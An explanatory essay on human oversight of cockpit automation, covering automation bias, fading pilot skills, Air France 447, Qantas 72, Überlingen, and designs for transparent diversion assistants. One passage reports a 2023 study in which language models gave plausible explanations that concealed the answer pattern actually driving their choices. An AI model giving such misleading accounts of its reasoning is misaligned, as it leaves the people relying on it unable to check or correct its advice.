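There is less evidence on AI assistants in the cockpit. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, links over-reliance on AI systems to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths. AI assistants could make automation harder for pilots to check. A pilot can compare a fire warning with the engine's readings in seconds, but if an assistant recommends a diversion airport after weighing weather, fuel, runways and medical care, fully checking the recommendation means redoing the work the assistant was supposed to save.

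In 2024, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues compared forms of computer support for diversion decisions with 32 professional pilots. Continuous help with gathering information encouraged pilots to think beyond what the system knew, and they decided faster when it also gave recommendations. The study mainly examined how pilots reasoned, whereas the older experiments measured how many of the machine's failures they caught. It leaves open whether pilots would still check an assistant after a year of good advice.

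### Which skills fade

Pilots who monitor automation also lose practice at manual control. Bainbridge expected control skills to deteriorate without use, especially judging how much to move a control and when. She also worried that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches in a full simulator with different amounts of automation. The co-pilot did what they asked but gave no advice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally or about something else.

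The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8% of the time on autopilot, 15% when hand-flying without a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and 23% when hand-flying with one. With so few pilots, these differences were not statistically significant. The exception was the missed approach, a busy climb away from the runway, where they missed 38% of their assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

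The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers normally handle. They had to navigate from radio beacons without the flight management computer, which none of them had practised recently. They missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures, then made the instruments give false readings. The pilots often had trouble recognising what had failed.

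Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like tying shoes or riding a bicycle, which people retain once they have learned them well, while cognitive skills require a person to stop and think. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer supports him. After four months without flying, pilots could still handle the controls but had lost much of their ability to remember procedures and keep track of the aircraft.

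Bainbridge was therefore right that skills fade, but the skills most at risk are harder to see than the ones she emphasised. An examiner watching a pilot fly a smooth approach by hand may see no sign that the pilot would struggle to work out which instrument is wrong.

Mind-wandering may help explain why pilots lose cognitive skills. In the experiment, pilots' thoughts wandered from the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, but only 6.9% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at the cognitive tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing may keep their cognitive skills, although a correlation among 16 people cannot establish that.

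### Air France 447

When automation stops suddenly, a pilot may have to use faded skills while startled. Startle, an involuntary reaction to a sudden event, can disrupt thought for several seconds. The pilot may also lack situation awareness, an understanding of what the aircraft is doing and what it will do next. The crew of Air France flight 447 had all of these problems.

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, carrying 228 people. About eight minutes after the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in charge, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, among tropical storms. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine power, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode without stall protection.

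At this point the aircraft was still flying normally. If the pilots had kept the nose angle and engine power about the same, it would have stayed close to level until valid airspeed readings returned about a minute later. Other crews had flown through similar losses of airspeed data. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet and slowed. The stall warning sounded briefly, and later continuously for 54 seconds. He added full power but kept pulling back. The wing stalled, and the aircraft began to fall with its nose still raised.

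The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. At about that time the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and descending at around 10,000 feet per minute. The measured speed had dropped so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data used for the warning. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action appeared to set off the alarm.

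None of the three pilots said that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

The BEA, the French investigation agency, published its final report in 2012. Its investigators thought startle had played a major part in the co-pilot's first control movements. They also found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. In the thin air at that height, a large control movement that would be harmless near the ground can be dangerous.

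The accident fits Bainbridge's argument about taking over much better than it fits explanations based on lost hand-flying skill or lost vigilance. The co-pilots had to diagnose a rare fault immediately, with false readings and confusing alarms. The captain, who had missed the beginning, had less than three minutes to understand the situation, while Bainbridge's plant operators took at least a quarter of an hour to understand theirs. People often cite the accident as proof that automation erodes hand-flying, but the training record shows that nobody had taught the co-pilots the skill they supposedly lost. Lost vigilance doesn't explain the accident either, because the crew were alerted when the autopilot disconnected.

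The Air France accident resembles one of the tests in the 747 simulator, where a blockage made every airspeed display wrong. Those pilots were highly experienced and knew that researchers were assessing them, but they still had trouble recognising instrument failures. The Air France crew made serious errors, but the simulator results make it less likely that they were simply unusually bad pilots.

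### Overtrust, undertrust and false alarms

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that people's trust in automation should match what it can do. Telling pilots to trust automation less, which is one response to these findings, does not aim for that match.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance in the current situation justifies. Overtrust means relying on it beyond what it can do, as when a crew follows a route adviser into conditions missing from the adviser's training data. Undertrust means not relying on a system that would do the job better, as when a crew switches off a reliable collision warning.

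Lee and See also pointed out that trust can be right on average but too coarse. A pilot might trust an autopilot moderately in all conditions, when it deserves great trust in calm air and very little in severe icing. According to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits*, the pilot Alex Fiorini told an industry safety meeting in October 2026 that pilots must know when cockpit automation stops helping. That is good advice, but the pilots who followed the false fire warning had already said that such a warning was not enough by itself.

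The students in Skitka's study also show that what people believe about an aid can differ from how they act on it. They undertrusted their aid by one measure, estimating that it detected about 81% of events when it detected 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. An airline that surveyed its pilots about their trust in a new system could therefore get reassuring answers from people who would still follow its mistakes.

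Trust also changes with experience. Hobbs and Li report that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose confidence quickly once it makes a mistake. In a study of an automatic ground collision avoidance system, a pilot said that pilots would probably turn the system off if it made one mistake.

False alarms can have the same effect even when a system catches every real danger. Suppose a terrain alarm sounds every time an aircraft is about to hit the ground, but also sounds falsely on one flight in 1,000. If the real danger arises on one flight in 100,000, crews will hear about 100 false alarms for every real one. A crew that ignores the alarm will be right about 99% of the time, but ignoring the real one could kill everyone on board. The alarm is quite accurate by ordinary standards, but most of its warnings are false because the danger is so rare.

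People on the ground also trade some of passengers' protection for fewer false alarms. In August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. A system at the airport could have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low, but the FAA, unknown to the passengers, had restricted it to stop nuisance alerts. US investigators mainly blamed the crew's conduct of the approach and listed the restriction as a contributing factor.

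### Is it fair to make people monitor?

People normally have a duty to do something only if they can do it. If people cannot reliably watch automation for rare failures, an employer who assigns them that duty seems to treat them unfairly, particularly if they will take the blame for a failure they miss. It also seems unfair to passengers, who depend on the people monitoring without knowing how often they miss failures.

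Two findings weaken Bainbridge's claim that the task is impossible. Mackworth's servicemen missed only about a quarter of the signals, and the people in the 1993 experiment monitored very well when they had nothing else to do. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from conditions that designers and airlines control. This makes the employer more responsible, because an airline that adds distracting work to a monitoring job is partly causing the failures that follow.

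Relieving pilots of the duty to monitor might also hurt passengers. Skitka's students did better overall with an imperfect aid than without one. If the same is true of an aircraft system, removing it to spare pilots an unfair task would expose passengers to more errors. Pilots also choose their job and are paid for it, although agreeing to watch a display does not make anyone better at it, and passengers have not agreed to take on the added risk.

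The main unfairness is relying on monitors as if they rarely missed anything. Suppose an automated function fails dangerously once in 100,000 flights, and pilots miss 40% of the failures, close to the rate among Skitka's students. A dangerous failure then goes uncorrected once in 250,000 flights. Designers treat pilots fairly if they accept that figure and add another safeguard. If they instead assume that the pilot will catch every failure, they count the risk as zero and leave the pilot to take the blame for any that are missed. Boeing did something similar with MCAS when it relied on pilots to react quickly but had tested their reactions only without the accompanying alarms.

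Airlines can reply that training, rotation and regular hand-flying make the duty feasible. The evidence differs for each.

Training reduces some errors. Skitka taught one group about automation bias and how to avoid it, and its members followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.84 under normal training. Telling people to verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. None of the training reduced omission errors, which are the errors a human monitor is there to prevent. Bainbridge wrote that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so crews should practise general problem-solving as well as fixed responses.

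There is good laboratory evidence for rotation. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided most of the decline in performance. Pilots on long flights also take turns to rest, but in much longer blocks. Swapping every half-hour would be awkward because the returning pilot needs time to understand the situation. If that took ten minutes, it would use up a third of each watch. Air France Flight 447 lost its airspeed data shortly after a crew change, while the captain was out of the cockpit.

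Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. In an experiment that Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1996, people took back an automated task for ten minutes and afterwards caught more of the automation's failures. Flying by hand also reduces pilots' mind-wandering, but it helps least with cognitive skills, which fade most. Of the 16 pilots in the 747 study, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. Two sometimes flew without either, and none practised navigating by radio beacons alone. To keep their cognitive skills, pilots would need to plan a descent, track their position and diagnose failures without seeing the computer's answer.

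Practising on passenger flights also exposes passengers to some risk to maintain skills that may protect other passengers years later. This seems acceptable in clear weather with a second pilot watching, but nobody should practise an airspeed failure with passengers on board. That practice belongs in a simulator, which costs airlines money and takes up pilots' working time. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely practise taking over.

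## Designing automation that crews can understand and direct

Training cannot fully make up for displays that hide what the automation is doing. Researchers have proposed design principles since the early 1990s, and they largely agree that pilots should be able to see what a system is doing, predict what it will do next, and change what it does without switching it off. It has been harder to show that a particular display achieves this. Showing people a machine's reasons helped them catch more of its mistakes in some experiments but led them to accept more mistakes in others.

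### Principles for the cockpit

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA guide for cockpit designers, Billings (1991) started from US regulations, which make the pilot in command responsible for the flight and give that pilot almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. He reasoned that pilots cannot command an operation if they have no active part in it or do not know what is happening, so automation must keep them involved and informed. Pilots must also be able to monitor the automation, which has to be predictable because they recognise a failure by comparing what a system does with what it normally does. Billings added that automation should monitor pilots, since they fail too, and that pilots and automation each need to know what the other intends.

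These principles would have changed several cockpit designs that surprised their crews. On the China Airlines 747 that rolled over in 1985, a display would have shown the captain how much control the autopilot was applying to hold the wings level. The Boeing 777's hold mode, which left the Asiana crew without speed protection, was less predictable than it should have been. If the crew enters the intended runway into the flight computer, the computer can warn them when they line up with a different one.

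Billings also thought designers should try to simplify a task before automating it, because a simple enough task may need no automation. *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996) extended the guidelines to air traffic management, and his book *Aviation Automation* followed in 1997. Billings drew the principles from accidents, incident reports and decades of work with pilots, not from controlled experiments, and he called many of them arguable. They can also conflict, since pilots need information to stay involved, but Billings warned that too much could leave them less aware of the aircraft's situation.

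In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) argued that people who work as a team enter a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, correct misunderstandings, and warn the others before dropping out. They turned this into ten requirements for automation. The icing example in the table is theirs, and the other cockpit examples are added for illustration.

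| Requirement | What it could change in a cockpit |
|---|---|
| Keep to the Basic Compact | The autopilot gives a warning before it reaches the point of disconnecting |
| Model the other members' intentions | The flight computer detects that the crew has abandoned the landing and stops guiding the aircraft to the runway |
| Be predictable | A button has the same effect in every phase of flight |
| Be directable | The crew can rule out one area of airspace without turning off the route planner |
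| Reveal status and intentions | The display shows the next change of mode before it happens |
| Interpret signals | An assistant holds back routine messages while the pilots are running an emergency checklist |
| Negotiate goals | When saving fuel conflicts with arriving on time, the crew chooses between them |
| Plan collaboratively | The crew can change one leg of a proposed route and keep the rest |
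| Manage attention | The autopilot reports that it is correcting for ice on one wing, before it runs out of control movement |
| Limit the cost of coordination | Pilots enter a piece of information once, and every system uses it |

Some of these requirements are hard to meet together. Klein and colleagues point out that a system that adapts to each pilot's habits may be more convenient but less predictable. They also note that alarms with fixed thresholds tend to sound too early, which annoys the crew, or too late, which leaves little time to prepare.

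*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) condensed most of the list into observability, predictability and directability. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had already called for observability and directability. Observability means team members can see the relevant parts of each other's status and knowledge of the task. Predictability means they can rely on each other's actions when planning their own. Directability means they can influence each other's behaviour, whether by command, warning or other means. Johnson and colleagues warn that designers should aim for enough of each property rather than the maximum, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

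They also offer a method for working out how much is enough. Designers list the abilities a task requires, then rate how well each team member can supply them. Wherever one member is weak and another can help, the interface has to make that help possible. For example, a diversion assistant might have no data on delays at an airport, while a pilot can get them from a controller. The analysis would reveal the gap, and the designers could add a field where the pilot can enter the delay. Johnson's team used the method to win a 2013 contest for simulated disaster-response robots. The win is encouraging, but the 26 teams differed in too many other ways to show how much the method contributed.

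### One diversion with two assistants

Suppose an airliner is an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closes the airport. The crew can divert to Hanover, the usual alternate, or to Berlin. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave pilots a similar problem. The fuel figures that follow are invented.

Airliners must keep a final reserve of 30 minutes' fuel. The crew expects to reach Hanover with 45 minutes of fuel above that reserve, and Berlin with 55. The airline wants the crew to land with at least 30 minutes of fuel above the reserve. The airline prefers Hanover because passengers can get from there to Hamburg sooner.

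One assistant displays only the word "Hanover" to pilots who can't land at Hamburg. They look for a reason to reject it, but the airport is familiar, the weather is good and the runway is dry, so they turn towards it. But the other aircraft bound for Hamburg also need somewhere to land, and many of them will choose Hanover. The assistant has no traffic data, and the pilots can't tell that from its screen. If they must circle for 40 minutes, they will have 5 minutes of fuel above the reserve, and an unexpected headwind could use that up.

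A more open assistant shows both airports, with Hanover first because it meets the fuel margin and shortens the passengers' journey. It gives the fuel figures as accurate to within 5 minutes, depending on the wind, and states beside them that they assume no delay. It also calculates what would change its advice. With the worst expected wind, the delay that Hanover can absorb is

45 − 5 − 30 = 10 minutes.

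The pilots ask about delays, and a controller tells them to expect 40 minutes at Hanover and 10 at Berlin. They enter both figures. With the worst wind, the fuel above the reserve would be 45 − 5 − 40 = 0 minutes at Hanover and 55 − 5 − 10 = 40 minutes at Berlin, so Berlin moves to the top of the list.

Berlin's runway is slightly wet, and the assistant marks this in red. The pilots judge that the runway is long enough to land on safely when wet, so they remove the warning from the ranking. If a passenger were seriously ill, the pilots could tell the assistant to rank airports by the time needed to reach a hospital, and might accept a smaller fuel margin to get there sooner.

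The open assistant is better than the one that displays a name, even though it has no more traffic data, because the pilots can see what information is missing while they still have time to get it.

### What pilots did with a real prototype

Zhang and colleagues recruited 32 pilots from four German airlines. In a desktop simulator, eight pilots used each of four versions of a diversion assistant. The first showed information about nearby airports in a table, without AI. The second ranked the airports in an emergency and recommended up to three. The third highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but made no recommendations. The fourth added emergency recommendations to these highlights.

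When Hamburg closed, the system recommended Hanover without considering traffic. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations also chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI. Four did so with continuous highlights and three with the combination. Only the difference between recommendations alone and no AI was statistically significant, and its size is very uncertain because there were so few pilots. The estimated risk was six times as high with recommendations alone, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from slightly below 1 to 39.

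The version with recommendations displayed its criteria, highlighted those an airport failed to meet, and let pilots edit them, which made it more open than one that only names an airport. The researchers had also told the pilots before the flight that the AI considered only what was in the table, but this general warning was not enough. Putting a traffic warning next to the recommendation, as in the invented example, might work better, but the study did not test this.

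Highlights could mislead pilots even when the system made no recommendation. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore although they considered the runway safe. Pilots who saw no highlights mentioned the wet runway briefly or not at all. A designer who sets the threshold for a red warning therefore influences the pilot's decision.

Recommendations saved less time than one might expect. After an engine failure, pilots with the combined version decided about two minutes faster than those without AI. In a medical emergency over the sea, pilots with the combined version were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference was only marginally significant. Many pilots with the combined version had already picked Casablanca as their emergency destination, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Those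 with only recommendations had to check the advice from scratch.

The exit interviews suggest that designers often explain the wrong thing. Only three pilots wondered why the system had recommended a particular airport, but 17 wanted to know what its figures covered, such as whether the fuel at the destination included the final reserve. Clear labels would answer most of those questions.

Letting pilots edit the criteria had mixed effects. One pilot reconsidered his preferred airport when he could not get it to the top of the list. Others adjusted the criteria until their preferred airport ranked first, then took the ranking as confirmation. An assistant that lets pilots edit the criteria should therefore show how much they had to change them to get that ranking.

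The "AI" in this study was a hand-tuned scoring formula, and 30 of the 32 pilots were first officers. The study is still unusually relevant because most research on AI advice tests members of the public on artificial tasks.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested transparency more directly. Participants directed simulated unmanned vehicles with a planning assistant that was wrong in three out of eight missions. They accepted and rejected its plans more accurately when it showed its reasoning, and more accurately still when it also showed its uncertainty. Their workload and response times did not increase.

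That result does not hold everywhere. In her 2014 doctoral thesis on military decision aids, Tove Helldin found that showing more of a system's reasoning could improve decisions but also make them slower and more demanding. Julia Wright and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory had people guide a simulated convoy with a route-planning assistant. Participants were less likely to follow bad advice when they saw the reasons for it, but they became complacent again when the researchers added information that was hard to interpret.

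Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. They relied more on the model's answers when these came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues had earlier found that when a system said it was unsure, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately.

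An explanation therefore seems to help when it includes something people can check. Pilots can compare a fuel figure with the gauges and ask a controller about a delay. A fluent paragraph about why Hanover is sensible gives them little to test, and it may not describe how the system reached its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose A on new questions and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern.

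*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) argues that generative AI should support the steps of a decision instead of supplying only the result, partly because this makes its output easier to review. Its aviation evidence is the diversion experiment, which did not use a language model. In 2025, Leon Reicherts and colleagues compared two language-model assistants for investment decisions. One recommended investments, while the other commented on the reasoning people had written down. People made slightly better decisions with the assistant that commented, but the one that recommended required less mental effort and offered more new ideas. Pilots in an emergency are short of time and attention, so airlines would need to test the slower method of commenting on reasoning in a cockpit before relying on this result.

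### Delegating without losing track

Pilots already delegate altitude changes to the autopilot. Newer designs would let them delegate larger tasks and attach conditions. Shively, Lachter and colleagues call such an arrangement a working agreement in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, a NASA concept paper. The agreement specifies who does what in a given situation. For example, the automation might follow a route on its own but ask the pilot before continuing if it detects a hazard. An agreement could also let the automation make small course changes by itself and propose larger ones only when they would save a set amount of fuel or time, so that it does not interrupt the crew whenever the wind shifts.

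Shively and colleagues also want information to flow both ways between the pilot and the automation. In a medical emergency, for example, a pilot may know more than the automation does about the hospitals near an airport, and needs a way to enter that information. Shively and colleagues list three abilities that automation usually lacks: evaluating a plan the pilot proposes, giving reasons for its own plan, and comparing the two.

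The best evidence for flexible delegation comes from a 2005 study in which Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people supervise up to eight simulated robots in a version of capture the flag. People who could choose between ready-made "plays" and steering the robots themselves did better than those restricted to one method. NASA tested its own features in a simulated ground station, where participants followed airline flights with and without them. Summer Brandt and colleagues reported that participants preferred having the features and felt they reduced workload. But Skitka's work with students had already shown that people's opinions of an aid may not match how they use it, so these ratings do not establish that the features helped anyone catch mistakes.

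Supporters of conditional delegation tend to underplay the risk that a crew will forget which working agreement is active, since each agreement is in effect another mode. An interface that lets pilots write their own conditions should display them in plain language and show what the system will do when each is met.

### Automation that watches the pilot

Auto GCAS is an example of Billings's principle that automation should monitor pilots. The University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype in which the pilot flies while the automation monitors and steps in when needed. Keeping the pilot involved in this way should help reduce both mind-wandering and skill loss.

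Air-Guardian, a system that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented in 2023, uses an eye tracker to measure where the pilot is looking. It compares this with the parts of the camera image that most influence a neural network trained to fly the aircraft. The pilot has control while the two match, and the network takes over when they diverge. The researchers tested the system on simulated fixed-wing flights and a real four-rotor drone, and found it most useful when information overload distracted the pilot.

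However, a difference in attention between the pilot and the network is weak evidence that the pilot has made a mistake. The pilot may be looking away from the runway at another aircraft, and a network trained on ordinary approaches may give that part of the image no weight. If the system took control at that moment, it could cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Displaying a question to the pilot would be safer when there is time.

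Automated monitoring can also weaken the pilots' own checks. Billings described how devices intended as a second line of defence had become the main one after years of reliable service. In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew took off from Detroit without extending the flaps, and the warning for this error did not sound. The crash killed 156 people. The crew should have found the error with their checklist, but Billings suggested that a usually reliable warning may have affected how carefully crews checked.

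Shively and colleagues suggest that automation might also track heart rate, blood pressure and gaze to check whether a pilot is fit to fly. Passengers have a strong interest in this, since a pilot can collapse or, very rarely, crash an aircraft deliberately. But the same data could reveal an illness that ends a career, or let an airline rank its pilots by how often they look away. Pilots who fear this may try to trick the sensors or avoid seeing a doctor, which would make passengers less safe.

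Much of this conflict depends on what happens to the data after the flight. A system can warn a drowsy pilot without storing a recording or sending one to the airline. US rules bar the FAA from using cockpit voice recordings to penalise pilots, and similar limits could apply to gaze and heart data, with an exception for accident investigators. Pilots should know what the sensors record, how long the data is kept and who can see it. Their consent alone is a weak safeguard if they would lose their jobs for refusing.

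### Is the machine a teammate?

Many of these designs treat automation as a member of the crew. Shively and colleagues want airlines to include it in crew resource management, the training that teaches crews to share information, challenge each other and use everyone's abilities. Critics think this is a mistake, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that designers should build powerful tools instead of imitating colleagues. Unlike software, a first officer who urges the captain to abandon a landing could die in a crash or lose a licence for giving bad advice. If pilots think of software as a colleague, they may trust its advice more than they should, and its manufacturer may find it easier to blame "the team".

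Billings defined automation as a tool or resource, but allowed that a tool might learn and carry out a task independently.

Teaming researchers can reply that their requirements concern coordination and do not depend on the machine caring about the outcome. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's lack of sight, but the person needs a way to tell it where to go. That need comes from how they work together, whatever the dog has at stake. Unlike a hammer, which does nothing on its own, a system that can change an aircraft's route while the pilot is busy has to show the pilot what it is going to do. Designers who treat such a system as an ordinary tool could fail to provide that information.

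This reply justifies the design requirements better than it justifies the word "teammate". Klein and colleagues conceded in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter the kind of agreement people make with each other, but thought that machines might eventually join a team as a young child or a novice does. Tokadlı and Dorneich (2023), in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies*, likewise say that systems are not yet true teammates. They built prototype delegation interfaces for single-pilot airliners and long space missions. Pilots in the airline study said that a human-like appearance would make them more willing to accept the system but would also raise their expectations of what it could do. Tokadlı and Dorneich report that trust falls if a system then disappoints people.

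Manufacturers can meet every requirement in the table without giving an assistant a name, a face or a friendly voice. Human-like features raise expectations, so manufacturers that add them should have to show that the features help crews catch errors, not only that pilots like them. Crew training can cover how to question and direct the automation, and should teach pilots that the captain and first officer are the only members of the cockpit team who can be held accountable for a decision.

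## Who has the last word, the pilot or the automation

A crew choosing between Hanover and Berlin has several minutes to question its assistant, but pilots close to a stall, the ground or another aircraft may have only seconds. Designers and regulators must therefore decide in advance whose command prevails when pilot and automation disagree. Their answers vary with the danger. Some airliners block commands that would exceed a limit, while others let the pilot exceed it by applying more force to the controls. Crews must follow a collision-avoidance instruction even if an air traffic controller contradicts it, though they usually fly the manoeuvre themselves. Automation can take control of an F-16 from its pilot for a few seconds, and it can take over some small aircraft completely and land them.

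### Limits a pilot can and cannot exceed

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can alter a command before it takes effect, and envelope protection uses this ability to keep the aircraft within set limits. Airbus and Boeing both fit envelope protection to their fly-by-wire airliners, but they disagree about what should happen when a pilot keeps pulling back on the controls after the aircraft reaches a limit.

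An Airbus with all its systems working follows a set of control rules called normal law. According to the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigators, normal law prevents the pilot from exceeding set limits on angle of attack, g-force, pitch, bank and speed. Pulling the sidestick fully back gives nearly all the lift the wing can produce but does not stall the wing, and holding the stick fully to one side banks the aircraft to a maximum of 67 degrees. If enough equipment fails, the computers switch to alternate law, which removes some of these limits, and then to direct law, which removes them all.

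On the Boeing 777, the pilot can override the flight computers' protections by using more force. Beyond about 35 degrees of bank, the computers turn the control wheel back towards level, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling. As the speed falls towards a stall, the control column becomes heavier to pull, but the pilot can still pull it.

The ditching of a US Airways A320 in the Hudson River in January 2009 supports Airbus's approach. Birds had disabled both engines, and the captain held the sidestick fully back during the last 50 feet of the descent. On an aircraft without protection, that could have caused a stall just above the water. The NTSB found that the protections let him pull fully back without that risk, and all 155 people on board survived. The same software also kept the nose from rising as far as he commanded in his final pull.

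Boeing's supporters can point to the China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in 1985. The captain pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, twice the load the structure was designed to carry in normal service. The force bent the wings and tore pieces off the tail, but the aircraft landed. A 2.5 g limit like Airbus's would have slowed the recovery and used more height, but bank protection might have prevented the dive.

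Accident records do not show which approach is safer. Airbus reports far fewer loss-of-control accidents among airliners with fly-by-wire envelope protection than among the previous generation, but it counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among the protected airliners.

### Qantas 72: protection acting on false data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the three units that supply its computers with airspeed, altitude and angle of attack began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected, and for two minutes the crew heard brief warnings that the aircraft was flying too slowly and others that it was flying too fast. The nose then dropped, although no message on the crew's displays had indicated a problem with the flight controls.

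*In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011) traces the drop to the way the computers filtered bad data. The computers normally averaged the angles of attack from the first two units. If one of those angles differed sharply from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single false spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could pass through the filter. On this flight the false angle was about 50 degrees, while the real one was about 2. The computers responded as they would to an approaching stall and lowered the nose.

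Two functions combined to make the movement severe. High-angle protection contributed 4 degrees of elevator movement, and a separate function that counters a tendency to pitch up contributed another 6, according to an explanation from the investigation reproduced in a pilots' forum thread, *AF447*.

The captain pulled back on his sidestick within about a second, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond. By then the force had thrown almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The nose dropped again within three minutes, but less sharply. The computers then switched to alternate law, which has no high-angle protection, and the crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

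This flight, often cited as an argument for letting pilots overrule the automation, is weaker evidence for that than it seems, because the command to lower the nose lasted less than two seconds. A captain with full authority might have softened the drop but could hardly have prevented the injuries. Better filtering would have prevented them, and Airbus redesigned the software accordingly. Seat belts would also have helped, since at least 60 seated passengers had not fastened theirs.

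The ATSB knew of no other case of the flaw in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, and thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse. Removing the protection from the whole fleet to prevent such an event could have exposed more passengers to stalls.

A longer false activation is a better argument for giving the pilot the last word. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in almost the same position. Because the two agreed, the computers rejected the third sensor, which was working. The protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off by holding the stick back. After consulting engineers on the ground, they switched off one of the air data units, which removed the protection. The following month, EASA ordered airlines to give crews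 a procedure for switching off two of the three units if the nose dropped and pulling back on the stick did not stop it.

That procedure gives Airbus pilots a kind of final authority, because they can make the computers abandon normal law. But a crew that does not know which switches to use cannot exercise this authority. The Lion Air crews were in a similar position with MCAS, even though Boeing favours leaving the final decision to pilots.

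### Why a collision warning outranks a controller

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, but most airliners also carry the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in case controllers fail. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest to each other. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, above 20,000 feet TCAS alerts the crew about 48 seconds before that point. At about 35 seconds it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate the advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

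On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft while moving between two screens to deal with a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and his main telephone line. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

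Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the DHL aircraft to descend. The DHL captain began descending. In the Tupolev, a co-pilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, then told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was approaching from the left. He missed the DHL crew's report that they were following a TCAS descent. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the first advisories, killing all 71 people.

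The controller's instruction might have worked if the DHL crew had ignored TCAS. By the time the two paths crossed, the Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet, from 36,000 to 34,890, enough to pass safely below a Boeing that stayed level. The TCAS instructions would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The collision happened because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. A rule about which to obey is therefore useful even if the machine is not always better than the controller, because each crew must be able to rely on what the other will do.

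There are good reasons for pilots to obey TCAS when it conflicts with the controller. TCAS issues an instruction only when the normal means of separation seem to have failed, so the controller may not understand the situation correctly. It coordinates its instructions between the aircraft, while the controller may not know that it has issued any. Pilots also have too little time to settle a disagreement by radio, since the designers expect them to start responding within about five seconds.

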